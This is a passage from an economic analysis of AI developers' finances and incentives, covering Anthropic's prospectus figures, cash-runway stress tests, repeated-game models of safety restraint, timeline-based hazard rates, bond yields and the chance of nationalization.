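Anthropic's prospectus is a better source than leaks because investors can sue the company for misleading them. Anthropic's net loss for the first nine months of 2026 was $104 billion, but $94.3 billion of this was a non-cash charge like OpenAI's, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3*. Its operating loss was only $1.3 billion.

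Mint reports that Anthropic had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June. The total of $131.7 billion was nearly as much as the $141.1 billion it had raised since its founding. Mowshowitz puts its cash flow in the first half of the year at a positive $3.9 billion. It therefore had no net burn, and dividing cash by burn gives no meaningful runway.

Of the $107.3 billion that headlines said was raised in Anthropic's November listing, about $2 billion went to the founders for their own shares. The company itself sold 956 million shares, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Prices Class A Common Stock IPO at 83 Dollars Per Share* (2026), bringing in $79.4 billion before fees. Together with the $26 billion from business partners and the money it held in June, this would give Anthropic about $237 billion.

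However, Anthropic has promised to spend far more than this. Mint reports that the company has $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, plus $150 billion to $175 billion in commitments without fixed amounts. About $70.7 billion of the fixed commitments falls due in the year after September 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO*. The Tribune reports that Anthropic expects to incur $447.5 billion of its computing commitments before December 2030. After the first year, payments would therefore average about $116 billion a year until then.

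Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* concludes that Anthropic can easily afford this if its revenue keeps growing exponentially, but could struggle if demand is nearing saturation. Revenue more than doubled in the second quarter and grew by 47 percent in the third. By the end of October it was running at $81 billion a year, according to *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $81 billion offering* (2026).

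The stress test below estimates how long Anthropic's cash would last if it couldn't raise any more money. The figures assume that Anthropic starts with $237 billion in October 2026, spends $22 billion a year on everything except computing (about its recent rate), and buys no computing beyond its fixed commitments.

| Yearly revenue from October 2026 | What happens to the cash |
|---|---|
| Doubles to $162 billion | Never runs out |
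| Stays at $81 billion | About $40 billion is left at the end of 2030 |
| Falls by a quarter | Runs out in mid-2030 |
| Falls by half | Runs out in August 2029 |

So even if its revenue stopped growing, Anthropic could probably pay its bills through 2030, although it would still have half of its commitments left to pay. In the third quarter, it spent $5 billion on expensive short-term computing capacity because it could not otherwise meet demand. It expects to buy more, which makes the test generous in this respect, but it would need much less of this capacity if demand fell.

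Anthropic's revenue seems unlikely to halve when it has been growing this fast, and if it did, the company could cut costs or sell shares. If the chance that it runs short of money within three years is between 5 and 10 percent, the hazard is about 2 to 4 percent a year. This is again a judgment, but only a very pessimistic one would make Anthropic's hazard as high as OpenAI's. In late 2025, Anthropic did not expect a profit until 2028, according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic’s IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI’s*. It reported its first operating profit in the second quarter of 2026, so forecasts for these companies can be wrong in either direction.

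The two companies' risks are also connected. Before Anthropic listed, an analyst at the research firm CFRA said in WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) that fears of an AI bubble had led to heavy selling of AI shares. A crash could reduce both developers' revenue and make investors unwilling to fund either of them. It could also hurt their suppliers. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that some of its computing providers depend on outside financing and might deliver late, or not at all, if they lost that financing.

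### Developers with a profitable parent

Google DeepMind has no runway of its own because Alphabet funds it from profits, which exceeded $100 billion in 2024. Meta also funds its AI research from its advertising business. Labs like these have almost no risk of running out of cash, but they face the risk that the parent company will lose interest or need the money elsewhere.

Lamont (1997), in *Cash Flow and Investment*, studied American oil companies after the price of oil collapsed in 1986. The companies cut investment in their non-oil subsidiaries, even though the fall in the oil price had not made those businesses less promising. A collapse in advertising revenue could similarly lead a parent company to cut its AI lab's budget. The parent would usually keep the lab's name and products, though, so the lab's reputation would retain some value.

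A rich parent company can also afford delays. If a three-month safety delay costs Alphabet $1 billion in sales, the company can absorb the loss without raising money from investors. A developer that depends on its next funding round may have to explain to investors why it missed its revenue target. But Alphabet may not choose to wait, and could equally use its money to outspend its competitors.

### What long computing contracts do

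A ten-year contract for computing capacity is some evidence that a developer has a long planning horizon. The developer's suppliers must also expect it to survive, or they would not build data centers for it.

A large computing contract is weaker evidence about a developer's planning horizon than it looks, since a developer that expects either enormous success or bankruptcy might sign the same contract. It would need the capacity if it succeeded, and its suppliers would bear much of the loss if it failed. Some of the commitments are also less binding than their size suggests. Anthropic is due to pay SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, $120.5 billion through 2029, but Mint reports that either side can cancel with 90 days' notice. Most of Anthropic's other computing contracts are noncancelable.

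A noncancelable contract can make delay more expensive. Suppose a developer could take in $6 billion of revenue in a quarter by releasing a model, and would need $4 billion of computing to serve it. If it can buy computing as it goes, a three-month delay costs it $2 billion, because it loses the revenue but saves the expense. If it has already committed to pay for the computing, the same delay costs $6 billion.

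In the notation used earlier, this raises the gain from cutting corners, T − R. If T increases from 16 to 19 while R and P stay at 10 and 6, the critical discount factor δ* rises from 0.6 to 0.69. With a detection lag of one year, the highest discount rate at which restraint is the better choice falls from 51 to 37 percent.

The size of the effect depends on what else the developer can do with the capacity. A developer with more customers than it can serve could use the capacity to run its existing models, or to run more safety tests on the delayed one. The Tribune quotes Anthropic as saying that customer demand has consistently exceeded its available computing power, so a delay now might leave little of its capacity idle. If demand fell short of the capacity Anthropic had reserved, the pressure to release new models quickly would be much stronger. Its commitments come to nearly $6 billion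 a month for the year after September 2026 and average almost $10 billion a month after that.

### Why financial distress weakens care

A company close to bankruptcy may cut corners even if its managers are very patient. Maksimovic and Titman (1991), in *Financial Policy and Reputation for Product Quality*, analyse firms that, as in Klein and Leffler's model, can lower quality at the same price and lose their reputation only later. A firm that needs cash quickly can use this delay to raise it, in effect borrowing from customers without their knowledge.

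Suppose a developer needs another $1 billion by the end of the year to avoid bankruptcy, and can save that amount by cancelling its safety tests. If it survives, its future business is worth $5 billion with a good reputation, but only $2 billion after the faults caused by cancelling the tests come to light. A financially secure company would keep the tests, because cancelling them saves $1 billion but loses $3 billion in future business. This developer would go bankrupt if it kept them, so it would cancel them to keep a business worth $2 billion, however low its discount rate.

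Debt can also weaken restraint between rivals. In *Capital Structure in Repeated Oligopolies*, Maksimovic (1988) shows that firms with too much debt cannot sustain collusion, because shareholders can walk away from a bankrupt firm. To put this in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, suppose the owners must pay lenders a fixed amount b every year. They keep R − b if they cooperate and T − b in the year they defect. During punishment, they keep P − b if this is positive, and otherwise they let the firm go bankrupt and keep nothing.

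As long as b is no more than P, the debt makes no difference, because it lowers all three payoffs equally. Once b exceeds P, bankruptcy protects the owners from part of the punishment, and the threshold becomes

δ* = (T − R)/(T − b).

| Yearly debt payment b | δ* | Highest tolerable rate with a one-year lag |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 6 | 0.60 | 51% a year |
| 8 | 0.75 | 29% a year |
| 9 | 0.86 | 15% a year |
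| 10 | 1.00 | None |

If the payments are 10, cooperation leaves the owners nothing, so they have no reason to protect it. Long computing contracts resemble debt because the payments are fixed and bankruptcy would end them. But they are less harmful than debt of the same size, because the developer gets computing power in return and may be able to resell what it doesn't need.

A competitor's weak finances can be a further reason to race. Chevalier (1995), in *Do LBO Supermarkets Charge More?*, studied local prices after supermarket chains took on large debts in leveraged buyouts, in which investors buy a company mostly with borrowed money. Prices rose where the chain's rivals were also deeply in debt, but fell where the rivals had little debt and one of them was large. These price cuts often came before the indebted chain left the area, and Chevalier suspects that the rivals were trying to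 drive it out. A rich AI developer might likewise refuse to slow down if it thought that a few more quarters of competition would use up a poorer rival's money.

### Evidence from airlines, supermarkets and recalls

Airlines provide some of the best evidence on whether companies in financial trouble neglect safety. In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) examined 35 large American passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986. Airlines with lower profits went on to have more accidents and other safety incidents, especially the smaller carriers. This relationship appeared even though airlines have obvious reasons to avoid crashes and regulators inspect them.

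Accidents, however, are rare and so hard to study. *How Do Firm Financial Conditions Affect Product Quality and Pricing?* (Phillips and Sertsios, 2013) used mishandled baggage and late flights instead. Service got worse when American airlines were in financial distress, and the airlines cut prices to bring in revenue quickly. Service improved again after an airline filed for bankruptcy. An American airline in bankruptcy can keep flying while the court holds off its creditors, so it has both the means and a strong reason to win passengers back. The damage therefore seems to occur mainly when a company is desperate for cash but still has to pay all its creditors.

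Matsa (2011) found a similar pattern in *Running on Empty?*, using the data American officials collect for the consumer price index, which show whether a product was in stock when they checked its price. Supermarkets that took on large debts ran out of products more often, apparently because they were saving cash on inventory. Customers notice an empty shelf immediately, so the detection lag was almost zero, and the repeated game would predict that supermarkets keep their shelves stocked at nearly any discount rate. A need for cash can evidently lead a firm to cut quality even when customers would punish it promptly.

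*Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures* (Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam, 2017) found that American companies with more debt, or a greater risk of financial distress, were more likely to have to recall products, and that their recalls tended to be more severe.

Comparisons like these cannot easily rule out that bad management causes both financial trouble and poor quality. Poor quality may also cause the financial trouble, as when an airline loses bags and then loses money because its passengers leave. Rose reduces this problem by relating accidents to earlier profits. Quality also improved in bankruptcy, which is hard to explain by bad management alone unless the airlines also replaced their managers. The four studies cover very different kinds of quality and still agree, so financial pressure is likely at least part of the cause.

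These findings apply less clearly to AI developers. OpenAI loses far more money than any of these companies did, but it does so by choice and investors have so far covered the losses, whereas an airline in distress has usually lost its lenders' confidence. The evidence is therefore a better guide to what OpenAI might do if a large funding round failed than to how it behaves while money is still available. If a round did fail, safety research that brings in no revenue would be easy to cut.

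### Needing a good name for the next round

Dependence on investors can also make a developer more careful. If it must raise money within two years, a scandal before then could put it out of business, whereas a developer with plenty of cash would lose only some customers.

Suppose a developer has two years of cash and an even chance of raising more. Its average cash hazard is then 35 percent a year, and with a discount rate of 12 percent, its effective rate is 47 percent. It is considering cutting a corner, which would be discovered in eighteen months. If the punishment is a loss of customers that leaves it with P = 6, restraint is worthwhile only at rates up to 34 percent, so the developer cuts the corner. If the scandal would also make investors refuse to fund it, P falls to zero and δ* to 0.375. Restraint is then worthwhile at rates up to 65 percent, so the developer does not cut the corner.

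This works only if investors would learn of the fault before investing and would care about it. The need to raise money gives a developer no reason to prevent a fault that takes three years to surface, because it will already have the money by then. Investors also look at revenue, so, as in Stein's model, a developer may skip a test to report higher sales just before a funding round. A developer short of cash therefore has particularly strong reasons both to avoid visible scandals and to save on precautions whose absence nobody will notice before the round closes.

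A stock-market listing creates a similar deadline. OpenAI filed confidentially for one in June 2026, but Sam Altman later said it would not list that year because of concerns about AI safety, according to CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports*. Tom's Hardware reports that some experts also see the delay as a sign of doubt about what public investors would pay for a company with such large losses. Either way, OpenAI could postpone the listing because it still had money from March. More funding could let it wait another one or two quarters, according to The Straits Times. With less cash, it might have had to list on whatever terms the market offered, in a year when any safety incident could lower the price.

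## What short AI timelines do to patience

Even a developer with plenty of cash may expect today's competition to end within a few years, when someone builds transformative AI. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) defines this as AI that changes the course of humanity at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. If a developer's leaders expect such AI soon, and think nobody will care afterwards which company tested its models properly in 2026, they have little reason to protect a good record.

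### From a forecast to a hazard rate

Forecasters usually give a median, the date by which they think an event is as likely as not to have happened. With a constant hazard rate h, the chance that the event has not happened after t years is e^(−ht). This equals one half at the median, so

h = ln 2 / (median in years), where ln 2 is about 0.693.

The table below adds this hazard to a 12 percent discount rate. It assumes that the stakes do not grow, that none of the reward for a good record survives the arrival (s = 0), and that δ* is still 0.6.

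| Median arrival | Hazard rate h | Effective discount rate ρ | Longest detection lag at which restraint pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 35% a year | 47% a year | 1.1 years |
| 5 years | 14% a year | 26% a year | 2.0 years |
| 24 years | 3% a year | 15% a year | 3.4 years |

A developer that expects transformative AI in two years would neglect a fault that surfaces after eighteen months, while one that expects it in 24 years would take care to avoid a fault that surfaces after three years.

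Some leaders' forecasts are close to the top row. In May 2026, The Decoder reported that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of an AI system building its own successor without human involvement at about 30 percent by 2027 and roughly 60 percent by the end of 2028. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) set March 2028 as the company's target for an automated AI researcher. A target isn't a median forecast, but if OpenAI's leaders gave themselves an even chance of meeting this one, their hazard rate would be even higher than Clark's.

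Forecasting panels expect a longer wait. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports median dates of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions. In July, the median forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, was that the first general AI system would arrive in October 2032.

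| Forecast | Event | Constant hazard it implies |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's target, at even odds | An automated AI researcher | 46% a year |
| Clark | An AI builds its successor unaided | 35% a year |
| Metaculus | The first general AI system | 11% a year |
| Superforecasters | Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | 3% a year |
| Experts | AGI | 3% a year |

Part of the gap comes from differing definitions. The institute's definition requires AI to outperform a top professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, which could take years longer than automating AI research. Its dates are also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert gives an 80 percent chance. Allowing for the other 20 percent lowers the experts' hazard rate to about 2 percent a year.

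None of these events would necessarily end the game. If Clark's event happened in two years and the race then took another two years to settle, the relevant median would be four years and the hazard 17 percent. Many warnings can't be converted into a hazard because they don't include a probability. For example, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, said that some people working on AI believe it could threaten human life by the end of the decade, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*. The word "could" is consistent with a 2 percent chance or a 60 percent chance.

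The hazard also depends on what the developers do. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared pacing to driving at 90 miles an hour when one could drive at 200. If the whole industry slowed down by that much, a two-year wait would become 4.4 years and the hazard would fall from 35 to 16 percent. With a discount rate of 12 percent, developers would have an effective rate of 47 percent if they expected a race and 28 percent if they expected pacing. The limit for a fault that surfaces after eighteen months is 34 percent, which lies between the two rates, so either expectation could be self-fulfilling. A single company can do little to slow the industry, and Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's prospectus that the company won't pace itself unless the rest of the industry does too.

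### Whether leaders act on their forecasts

Leaders of AI developers have reasons to claim shorter timelines than they believe. A short timeline attracts investors and staff, and it can also strengthen a call for regulation. Their financial and career decisions are better evidence of their beliefs than their public statements.

According to the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), people in San Francisco are betting tens of billions of dollars, and their own careers, on the belief that another industrial revolution is near. The five largest American technology companies are taking a similar risk. According to *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026), they made $380 billion of capital investments in 2025, were on course to roughly double that in 2026, and risk bankruptcy unless their expected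 profits grow in proportion. Anthropic's plans also depend on rapid progress. Mowshowitz reads its core business plan as "closing the loop", or having AI improve AI, and says the company claims it will otherwise lose to its rivals.

This spending is good evidence that the leaders expect very capable AI soon, but weaker evidence that they expect nothing to matter afterwards, because a data center pays for itself only if there are still customers and money still buys things. Anthropic's founders kept almost all their shares when the company listed and have pledged most of them to charity, which makes more sense if they think money will still be useful in the 2030s. They could also have kept the shares as a bet on the few years before then, or to avoid alarming investors.

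### Larger stakes and cheaper money

Believing in short timelines can also make a developer more patient. If AI is about to become far more useful, a reputation worth $1 billion today may be worth several times as much in two years, and a scandal would cost more then. The formula for ρ includes this growth in the stakes as the rate γ. For a developer with a discount rate of 12 percent and an arrival hazard of 35 percent, stakes that grow 40 percent a year lower the effective rate from 47 to 7 percent. The developer would then care about a fault that surfaces after several years, provided the growth lasted that long.

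That calculation assumes all three payoffs grow together. But if leaders think a small lead will soon be very valuable, T rises faster than R and P, which raises the critical discount factor. A boom that mainly raises the payoff from being first therefore makes restraint harder at any level of patience.

Transformative AI could also lower the value of money. In *Pricing Transformative AI*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) model an uncertain date after which investors no longer care what they own, because of either human extinction ("doom") or such abundance that everybody can have whatever they want ("bliss"). A bond that pays $100 in ten years is worthless if either comes first, so bond prices can't be used to tell whether investors fear doom or hope for bliss.

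A good record could still benefit a developer's leaders after bliss, but not after doom, because extinction leaves nobody to trust them. In a world of abundance, money would lose its value, but people might still compete for influence and respect. Leaders who value a good record for those reasons would keep some of its reward.

Developers who expect money to lose its value soon also have less reason to cut corners for profit. A founder whose shares are worth nearly $20 billion could hardly spend another billion before 2029. If money then lost its value, the extra billion would be almost as useless as the billions a later scandal might cost. A lead over rivals would still be tempting, because it might bring power over what happens next.

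### What interest rates imply

Chow and colleagues argue that if investors expected transformative AI soon, real interest rates (interest rates after inflation) should be higher in the bond market. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect to be dead. When people save less, borrowers have to pay higher rates.

In their simplest model, the real interest rate equals time preference plus g/σ. Time preference is the rate at which people discount the future when their spending is not growing, g is the growth rate of consumption, and σ measures people's willingness to shift spending between years. With a time preference of 1 percent and σ = 1, the interest rate is 2 percent when growth is 1 percent, and 31 percent when growth is 30 percent, their benchmark for transformative AI. A yearly risk of extinction adds directly to time preference,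 just as a hazard adds to ρ.

Actual rates are far lower. The real yield on thirty-year US government bonds was 3.19 percent on 23 November 2026, according to *US-Anleihen* (2026). Even if fear of extinction accounted for all of that yield, the implied risk of extinction would be only about 3 percent a year, and the median date about 22 years away. In their original post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used similar reasoning to conclude that either transformative AI is a long way off or markets are badly wrong. In March 2026, when the yield was 2.75 percent, Halperin still held that markets were not pricing in the AI timelines common in San Francisco. He added that it is easier to rule out growth of 30 percent from interest rates than growth of 5 percent.

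Real yields have risen since then. Enna (2026), in *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%*, reports that an August auction of thirty-year inflation-linked bonds produced the highest real yield for that term since October 2001. Yasmin (2026), in *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise*, quotes a JPMorgan Private Bank strategist who suggested that investors might be expecting an AI-driven productivity boom. Other investors point to the large supply of new bonds. Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, reports that companies such as Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had issued almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, double the total for 2025, while governments were also borrowing heavily. That supply could raise yields even if bond buyers don't expect transformative AI.

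Economists disagree about whether AI will raise or lower interest rates. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, raised his estimate of the long-run real rate because of higher productivity, while the Fed's chair, Kevin Warsh, thinks AI will hold down inflation and so permit lower rates (Christensen and Rudebusch 2026, *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*). In a February poll of economists cited in Robeco's *Divergent*, nearly 60 percent expected AI to have a negligible effect on the neutral real rate.

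The long-run real rate has risen by about one percentage point since 2020, but Christensen and Rudebusch's four estimates of it fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points over the three-day periods around AI releases. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, also found that yields fell around 30 major releases between November 2022 and December 2025. The average decline was more than 0.1 points at some maturities, and yields stayed lower for about six weeks. The declines were concentrated around releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected general AI sooner, although such news should raise yields in Chow and colleagues' model.

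Uncertainty could explain why yields don't rise, since people who are unsure whether AI will enrich or impoverish them may save more. With a time preference of 1 percent and σ = 0.5, the interest rate is 3 percent if growth is certain to be 1 percent, or if expected growth is 5 percent with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. But Andrews and Farboodi find that changes in uncertainty account for little of the fall in yields. In their simple model, each release instead lowered expected growth by about 0.05 points a year, or the yearly chance of doom or bliss by about 0.1 points.

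AI may also enrich people who own shares while those who buy safe bonds expect to lose out. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) outlines a model by the economist Caleb Maresca in which the safe interest rate falls to near zero even though growth rises from 2 to 11 percent. An earlier reply, Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". Chow and colleagues themselves accept that growth might not raise interest rates if new products keep extra money desirable, or if people care only about how their spending compares with everyone else's, though extinction risk would still raise them.

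Low interest rates are therefore good evidence against a general expectation of imminent extinction and weaker evidence against a general expectation of rapid growth. They provide little evidence about what the people who run AI companies believe. Since investors' required returns do not seem to include a 35 percent hazard, adding the leaders' own hazard to a discount rate taken from financial markets does not count the same risk twice. Ten-year government debt now pays 4.92 percent rather than the 4 percent assumed earlier, which would raise the return that public shareholders require from 11.5 to 12.4 percent.

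### When the end is in sight

Using a hazard rate assumes that the competition between developers could end at any time. If developers can see the end approaching, restraint may fail much earlier. Nobody has a reason to hold back in a known last round, so holding back in the round before can't secure later cooperation, and the same logic applies to every earlier round. Game theorists call this reasoning backward induction.

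Suppose everyone knew that transformative AI would arrive on 1 January 2029 and make all earlier conduct irrelevant. If developers took a year to detect a rival cutting corners, they would discover any corner-cutting in 2028 too late to retaliate, so they would all cut corners that year. The threat of retaliation in 2028 would then deter nobody in 2027, since rivals would cut corners in 2028 anyway. By the same reasoning, restraint would fail in 2026.

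In reality, nobody knows the date, but uncertainty preserves restraint only if the game is always likely enough to continue. With a one-year lag and δ* = 0.6, even a developer that doesn't discount at all needs at least a 60 percent chance that the game will continue for another year, which means a continuous hazard rate of at most 51 percent per year.

Clark's forecast shows how a rising hazard can break this condition. If "by 2027" means by the end of that year, his figures imply a hazard of about 22 percent a year until then and 56 percent during 2028. If the event ended the game and the hazard stayed at 56 percent after 2028, fear of punishment could not sustain restraint in 2028. Rivals who foresaw this would have no future restraint to preserve in 2027, so restraint would fail then too, even though 22 percent is well within the limit. A constant hazard of 35 percent would give the same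 chance of arrival by the end of 2028 but leave restraint possible throughout.

The hazard might well rise if AI speeds up its own development. According to the Los Angeles Times, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI.

But a decision-maker's estimate of the hazard can also fall, since each year without transformative AI is evidence that it is further away. Suppose a leader thinks the true hazard is equally likely to be 50 percent or 3 percent a year, an average of 26.5 percent. After three years without transformative AI, the higher figure is much less plausible and the average falls to about 12 percent. A leader who is unsure of the hazard should therefore give distant faults more weight than today's average suggests.

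### Doubts about the rival

Cooperation can survive a known deadline if the players are slightly unsure of each other's strategy. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson, 1982) studies players who think there is a small chance that the other follows tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the opponent's last move. A selfish player then has a reason to cooperate, because defecting early would end profitable cooperation. The paper shows that the number of rounds in which anyone defects has an upper limit that does not depend on the game's length.

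A simpler case with grim trigger shows where such a limit comes from. Suppose two developers each see a 10 percent chance that the other is committed to grim trigger, meaning it will pace until the end unless someone races. N rounds remain, neither discounts future payoffs, and a developer that paces while the other races earns nothing in that round.

- A developer that races now shows that it is not committed, so both race from then on. It earns at most 16 + 6(N − 1).
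- A developer that paces until the other races earns 10N if the other is committed. If the other is not, it earns at least 6(N − 1).

If each developer gives the other a 10 percent chance of being committed, pacing is the better choice for both as long as at least 39 rounds remain, so both pace until fewer remain. If each gave the other a 25 percent chance, 15 rounds would be enough. Restraint may last longer, but the argument doesn't guarantee it.

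If rounds last a month, 39 rounds take more than three years, so developers that expect the race to end in two can't rely on the argument. Fifteen months would fit within that time. Public commitments could matter here if rivals find them credible. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei said that the company would pace its training and deployment for as long as safety required. Anthropic is also unwilling to slow down alone, so its position resembles the conditional promise in the example. Rivals would have to believe that Anthropic might keep that promise even when the race was almost over.

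In laboratory games with a known end, people gradually cooperate less as they gain experience. In *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2018) reanalysed earlier experiments and ran a new one with games of four or eight rounds. People were more likely to begin by cooperating when the game was longer or defection less tempting, although backward induction predicts defection from the start in all of these games.

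After many games, participants tended to cooperate until a certain round, as long as their partner did, and then defect. With more experience, they began to defect earlier. Simulations based on their behavior suggest that cooperation can unravel very slowly when it is valuable.

Developers won't get this practice, but they can work out the logic in advance or hire someone who already has. And even inexperienced players often defect near the end of the game, and in AI development the end is when the models are most capable and carelessness is most dangerous.

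### Whether today's record will matter afterwards

The analysis so far is based on the assumption that a developer's behavior now has little or no effect on what happens after the arrival. If this is wrong, even a very short timeline may do little to reduce patience.

The assumption would hold after some kinds of arrival. In the worst case, a disaster kills the people who might have rewarded good conduct, although in the race models that danger can itself be a reason to slow down. One company could gain such a large advantage that it no longer needs customers or its rivals' consent. Or a government could take over the technology and ignore developers' records when choosing who should run it. Even in a less dramatic transition, new models might be so different from the old ones that customers see no point in asking how a developer tested its systems in 2026.

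But the arrival may take years, during which people would hand over more decisions to AI. A company that now lets a model draft its emails can check the results. If it later lets a model run its finances, using reasoning that no employee can follow, it must rely much more on the developer's record. Better AI might also find faults in old training data and internal messages that nobody could have found before. That would shorten the detection lag for the kind of neglect that is hardest to deter today.

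*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models how wealth acquired before transformative AI arrives could become more valuable. It assumes that a household's wealth at that point determines how much automated labor it will control. In the model, households compete to accumulate wealth beforehand, and one-year interest rates rise to between 10 and 16 percent, compared with about 3 percent without that competition. A developer's good record would be valuable for the same reason if governments, customers or rivals used past conduct to decide who should control advanced AI. But if they favored whoever had the most computing power or the best model, developers would have an incentive to race.

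The surviving share s can express both possibilities. It is the expected value of today's record after the arrival, divided by its value before. The figures below are invented.

| What happens after the arrival | Chance | Value of today's record, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| Disaster, or a winner that needs nobody's trust | 60% | 0 |
| Business continues and people half remember | 30% | 0.5 |
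| The stakes are larger and trust is essential | 10% | 3 |

Here s is 0.45, so an arrival hazard of 35 percent adds only 19 points to the effective discount rate. If the record became ten times as valuable in the last case, s would be 1.15, and the expected arrival would lower the rate slightly. The developer would then be more patient, even though it still thought its record would probably be worth nothing. This effect occurs only once, so the formula overstates it for faults that surface long after the arrival.

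To judge how patient a developer is, one therefore has to know both when its leaders expect advanced AI to arrive and whether they think the rewards will go to whoever builds it first or to whoever has earned enough trust to be left in control of it. An investor or regulator could ask the leaders directly and compare their answer with what they do when being careful would mean losing the lead.

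## Nationalization, regulation and acquisition as ends of the game

A developer with plenty of cash and years to go before transformative AI can still lose control of its future if a government takes it over or changes the rules of competition, or if another company buys it. Each event adds h(1 − s) to the effective discount rate, where h is the event's yearly hazard and s is the share of the reward for a good record that survives it. Even a likely event may therefore have little effect on patience if most of that reward survives. The table below shows how a 10 percent hazard affects a developer with a discount rate of 12 percent, assuming that nothing else could end the game, the stakes do not grow and δ* is 0.6.

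| Surviving share s | Change in ρ | Effective discount rate ρ | Longest detection lag at which restraint pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +10 points | 22% a year | 2.3 years |
| 0.5 | +5 points | 17% a year | 3.0 years |
| 0.8 | +2 points | 14% a year | 3.6 years |
| 1 | None | 12% a year | 4.3 years |
| 1.2 | −2 points | 10% a year | 5.1 years |

At s = 0.8, the event adds only 2 points to the effective rate, the same as a 2 percent yearly chance of losing everything. In the last row, the event makes a good record more valuable, perhaps because the government starts favoring developers with few incidents when it awards contracts. The formula also covers small, recurring setbacks. If a developer expected one dispute with the government every year, each destroying 3 percent of the value of its record, its effective rate would rise by about 3 points.

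### How likely nationalization is

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would have some form of project to build artificial general intelligence. He argued that a startup could not protect such a technology from foreign spies and should not be in command of it. He expected the labs to join more or less voluntarily rather than be seized by soldiers, and thought they might end up working for the government much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do.

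Governments can also take control gradually, without owning any shares, by requiring security clearances, restricting exports, attaching conditions to contracts or demanding a say over releases. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* warns that the word "nationalization" can obscure what is happening. It observes that the US and Chinese governments are both increasing their oversight, and argues that total control would depend on how they see the risks and on major advances in the technology.

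The surviving share depends heavily on the kind of control. Manifold's *Will any of the below AI companies be nationalized*, a question on a play-money forecasting site, lists several signs of total nationalization: employees become federal staff with security clearances, the government owns and classifies the research, and nobody else may legally distribute the products. A developer in this position no longer has customers of its own. If the government takes only a minority stake, the managers keep their jobs and their customers.

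Forecasters have mostly considered government control short of full nationalization. In Manifold's *Will the US government take control of OpenAI or its major technologies*, the government needs dominant, though not necessarily complete, managerial authority to count as taking control. The chance fell from 37 percent in November 2024 to 21 percent in early 2026. In Metaculus' *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025), 82 forecasters put the chance at 20 percent in November 2025. On Kalshi, where people bet real money, the price implied a chance of 37 percent in March 2026, according to PredictMarketCap, and 40 percent by June, according to Octagon AI.

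| Forecast | What the government would control | Chance | Constant hazard it implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, November 2025 | Any US AI company or project, before 2029 | 20% | 7% a year |
| Manifold, early 2026 | OpenAI or its major technologies, before 2030 | 21% | 6% a year |
| Kalshi, June 2026 | Any private AI company or project, before 2030 | 40% | 14% a year |

The Kalshi figure deserves the least weight. Traders had exchanged only 419 contracts, each worth at most a dollar, so one person with a few hundred dollars could have moved the price. The figure is also the probability that the government takes over at least one AI company, not any particular one. If the government would take over five leading developers together, each faces a 14 percent risk, but if it would pick one of the five at random, each faces about 3 percent. The Metaculus forecast has the same ambiguity, and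 it predates the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

An estimate of about 5 percent a year seems reasonable for the chance that a particular large American developer is nationalized. Little of its commercial safety record would survive the takeover, although the government might let the most trusted managers stay. If the share that survives, s, is 0.2, nationalization adds 4 percentage points to the effective discount rate.

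Some of the risk of a government takeover may already be counted in the hazards for running out of cash and for the arrival of advanced AI. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier proposes turning the labs into publicly run national laboratories if they fail in the financial markets. That takeover would follow a failed funding round, which the cash hazard already includes. Likewise, if the government steps in because transformative AI is close, the takeover and the arrival are largely one event.

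The developers' own leaders may also be less worried than the forecasters. According to Developments Today's *A Growing Fear in Silicon Valley*, Sam Altman has thought about nationalization and sees why people might regard building general AI as a government project, but doesn't think it likely on the current trajectory. Alex Karp, head of the defense software company Palantir, thinks nationalization is inevitable if AI companies threaten office jobs while refusing to work with the military. Altman's opinion affects OpenAI's patience more directly than Karp's does, because OpenAI's conduct depends on what its own leaders believe.

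### What the US government has done so far

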